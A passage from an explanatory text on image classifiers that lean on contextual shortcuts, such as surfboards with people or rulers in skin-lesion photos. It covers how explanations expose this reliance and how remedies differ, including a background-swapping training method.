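An average doesn't show which mistakes matter, though. A detector that finds surfboards only when a person is present will do well on beach photographs and badly in a shop that sells surfboards. Context becomes a shortcut when the network uses it in place of evidence the task requires and its link to the class can fail in use. A ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion is an example, because it reflects how a clinic takes pictures and not whether the lesion is malignant. An explanation can reveal that a network relies on the ruler or the road, but deciding whether this is acceptable requires understanding the task and testing the network on images where the usual link is absent.

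The remedy also depends on where the context comes from. If it comes from the vector, the analyst should refit the vector on balanced photographs and leave the network alone. If the network has learned a shortcut, the training has to change. Refitting the vector would then make the explanation look better, but the detector would still miss surfboards. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) changes the training images by cutting out the objects, filling the gaps and pasting the objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the class.
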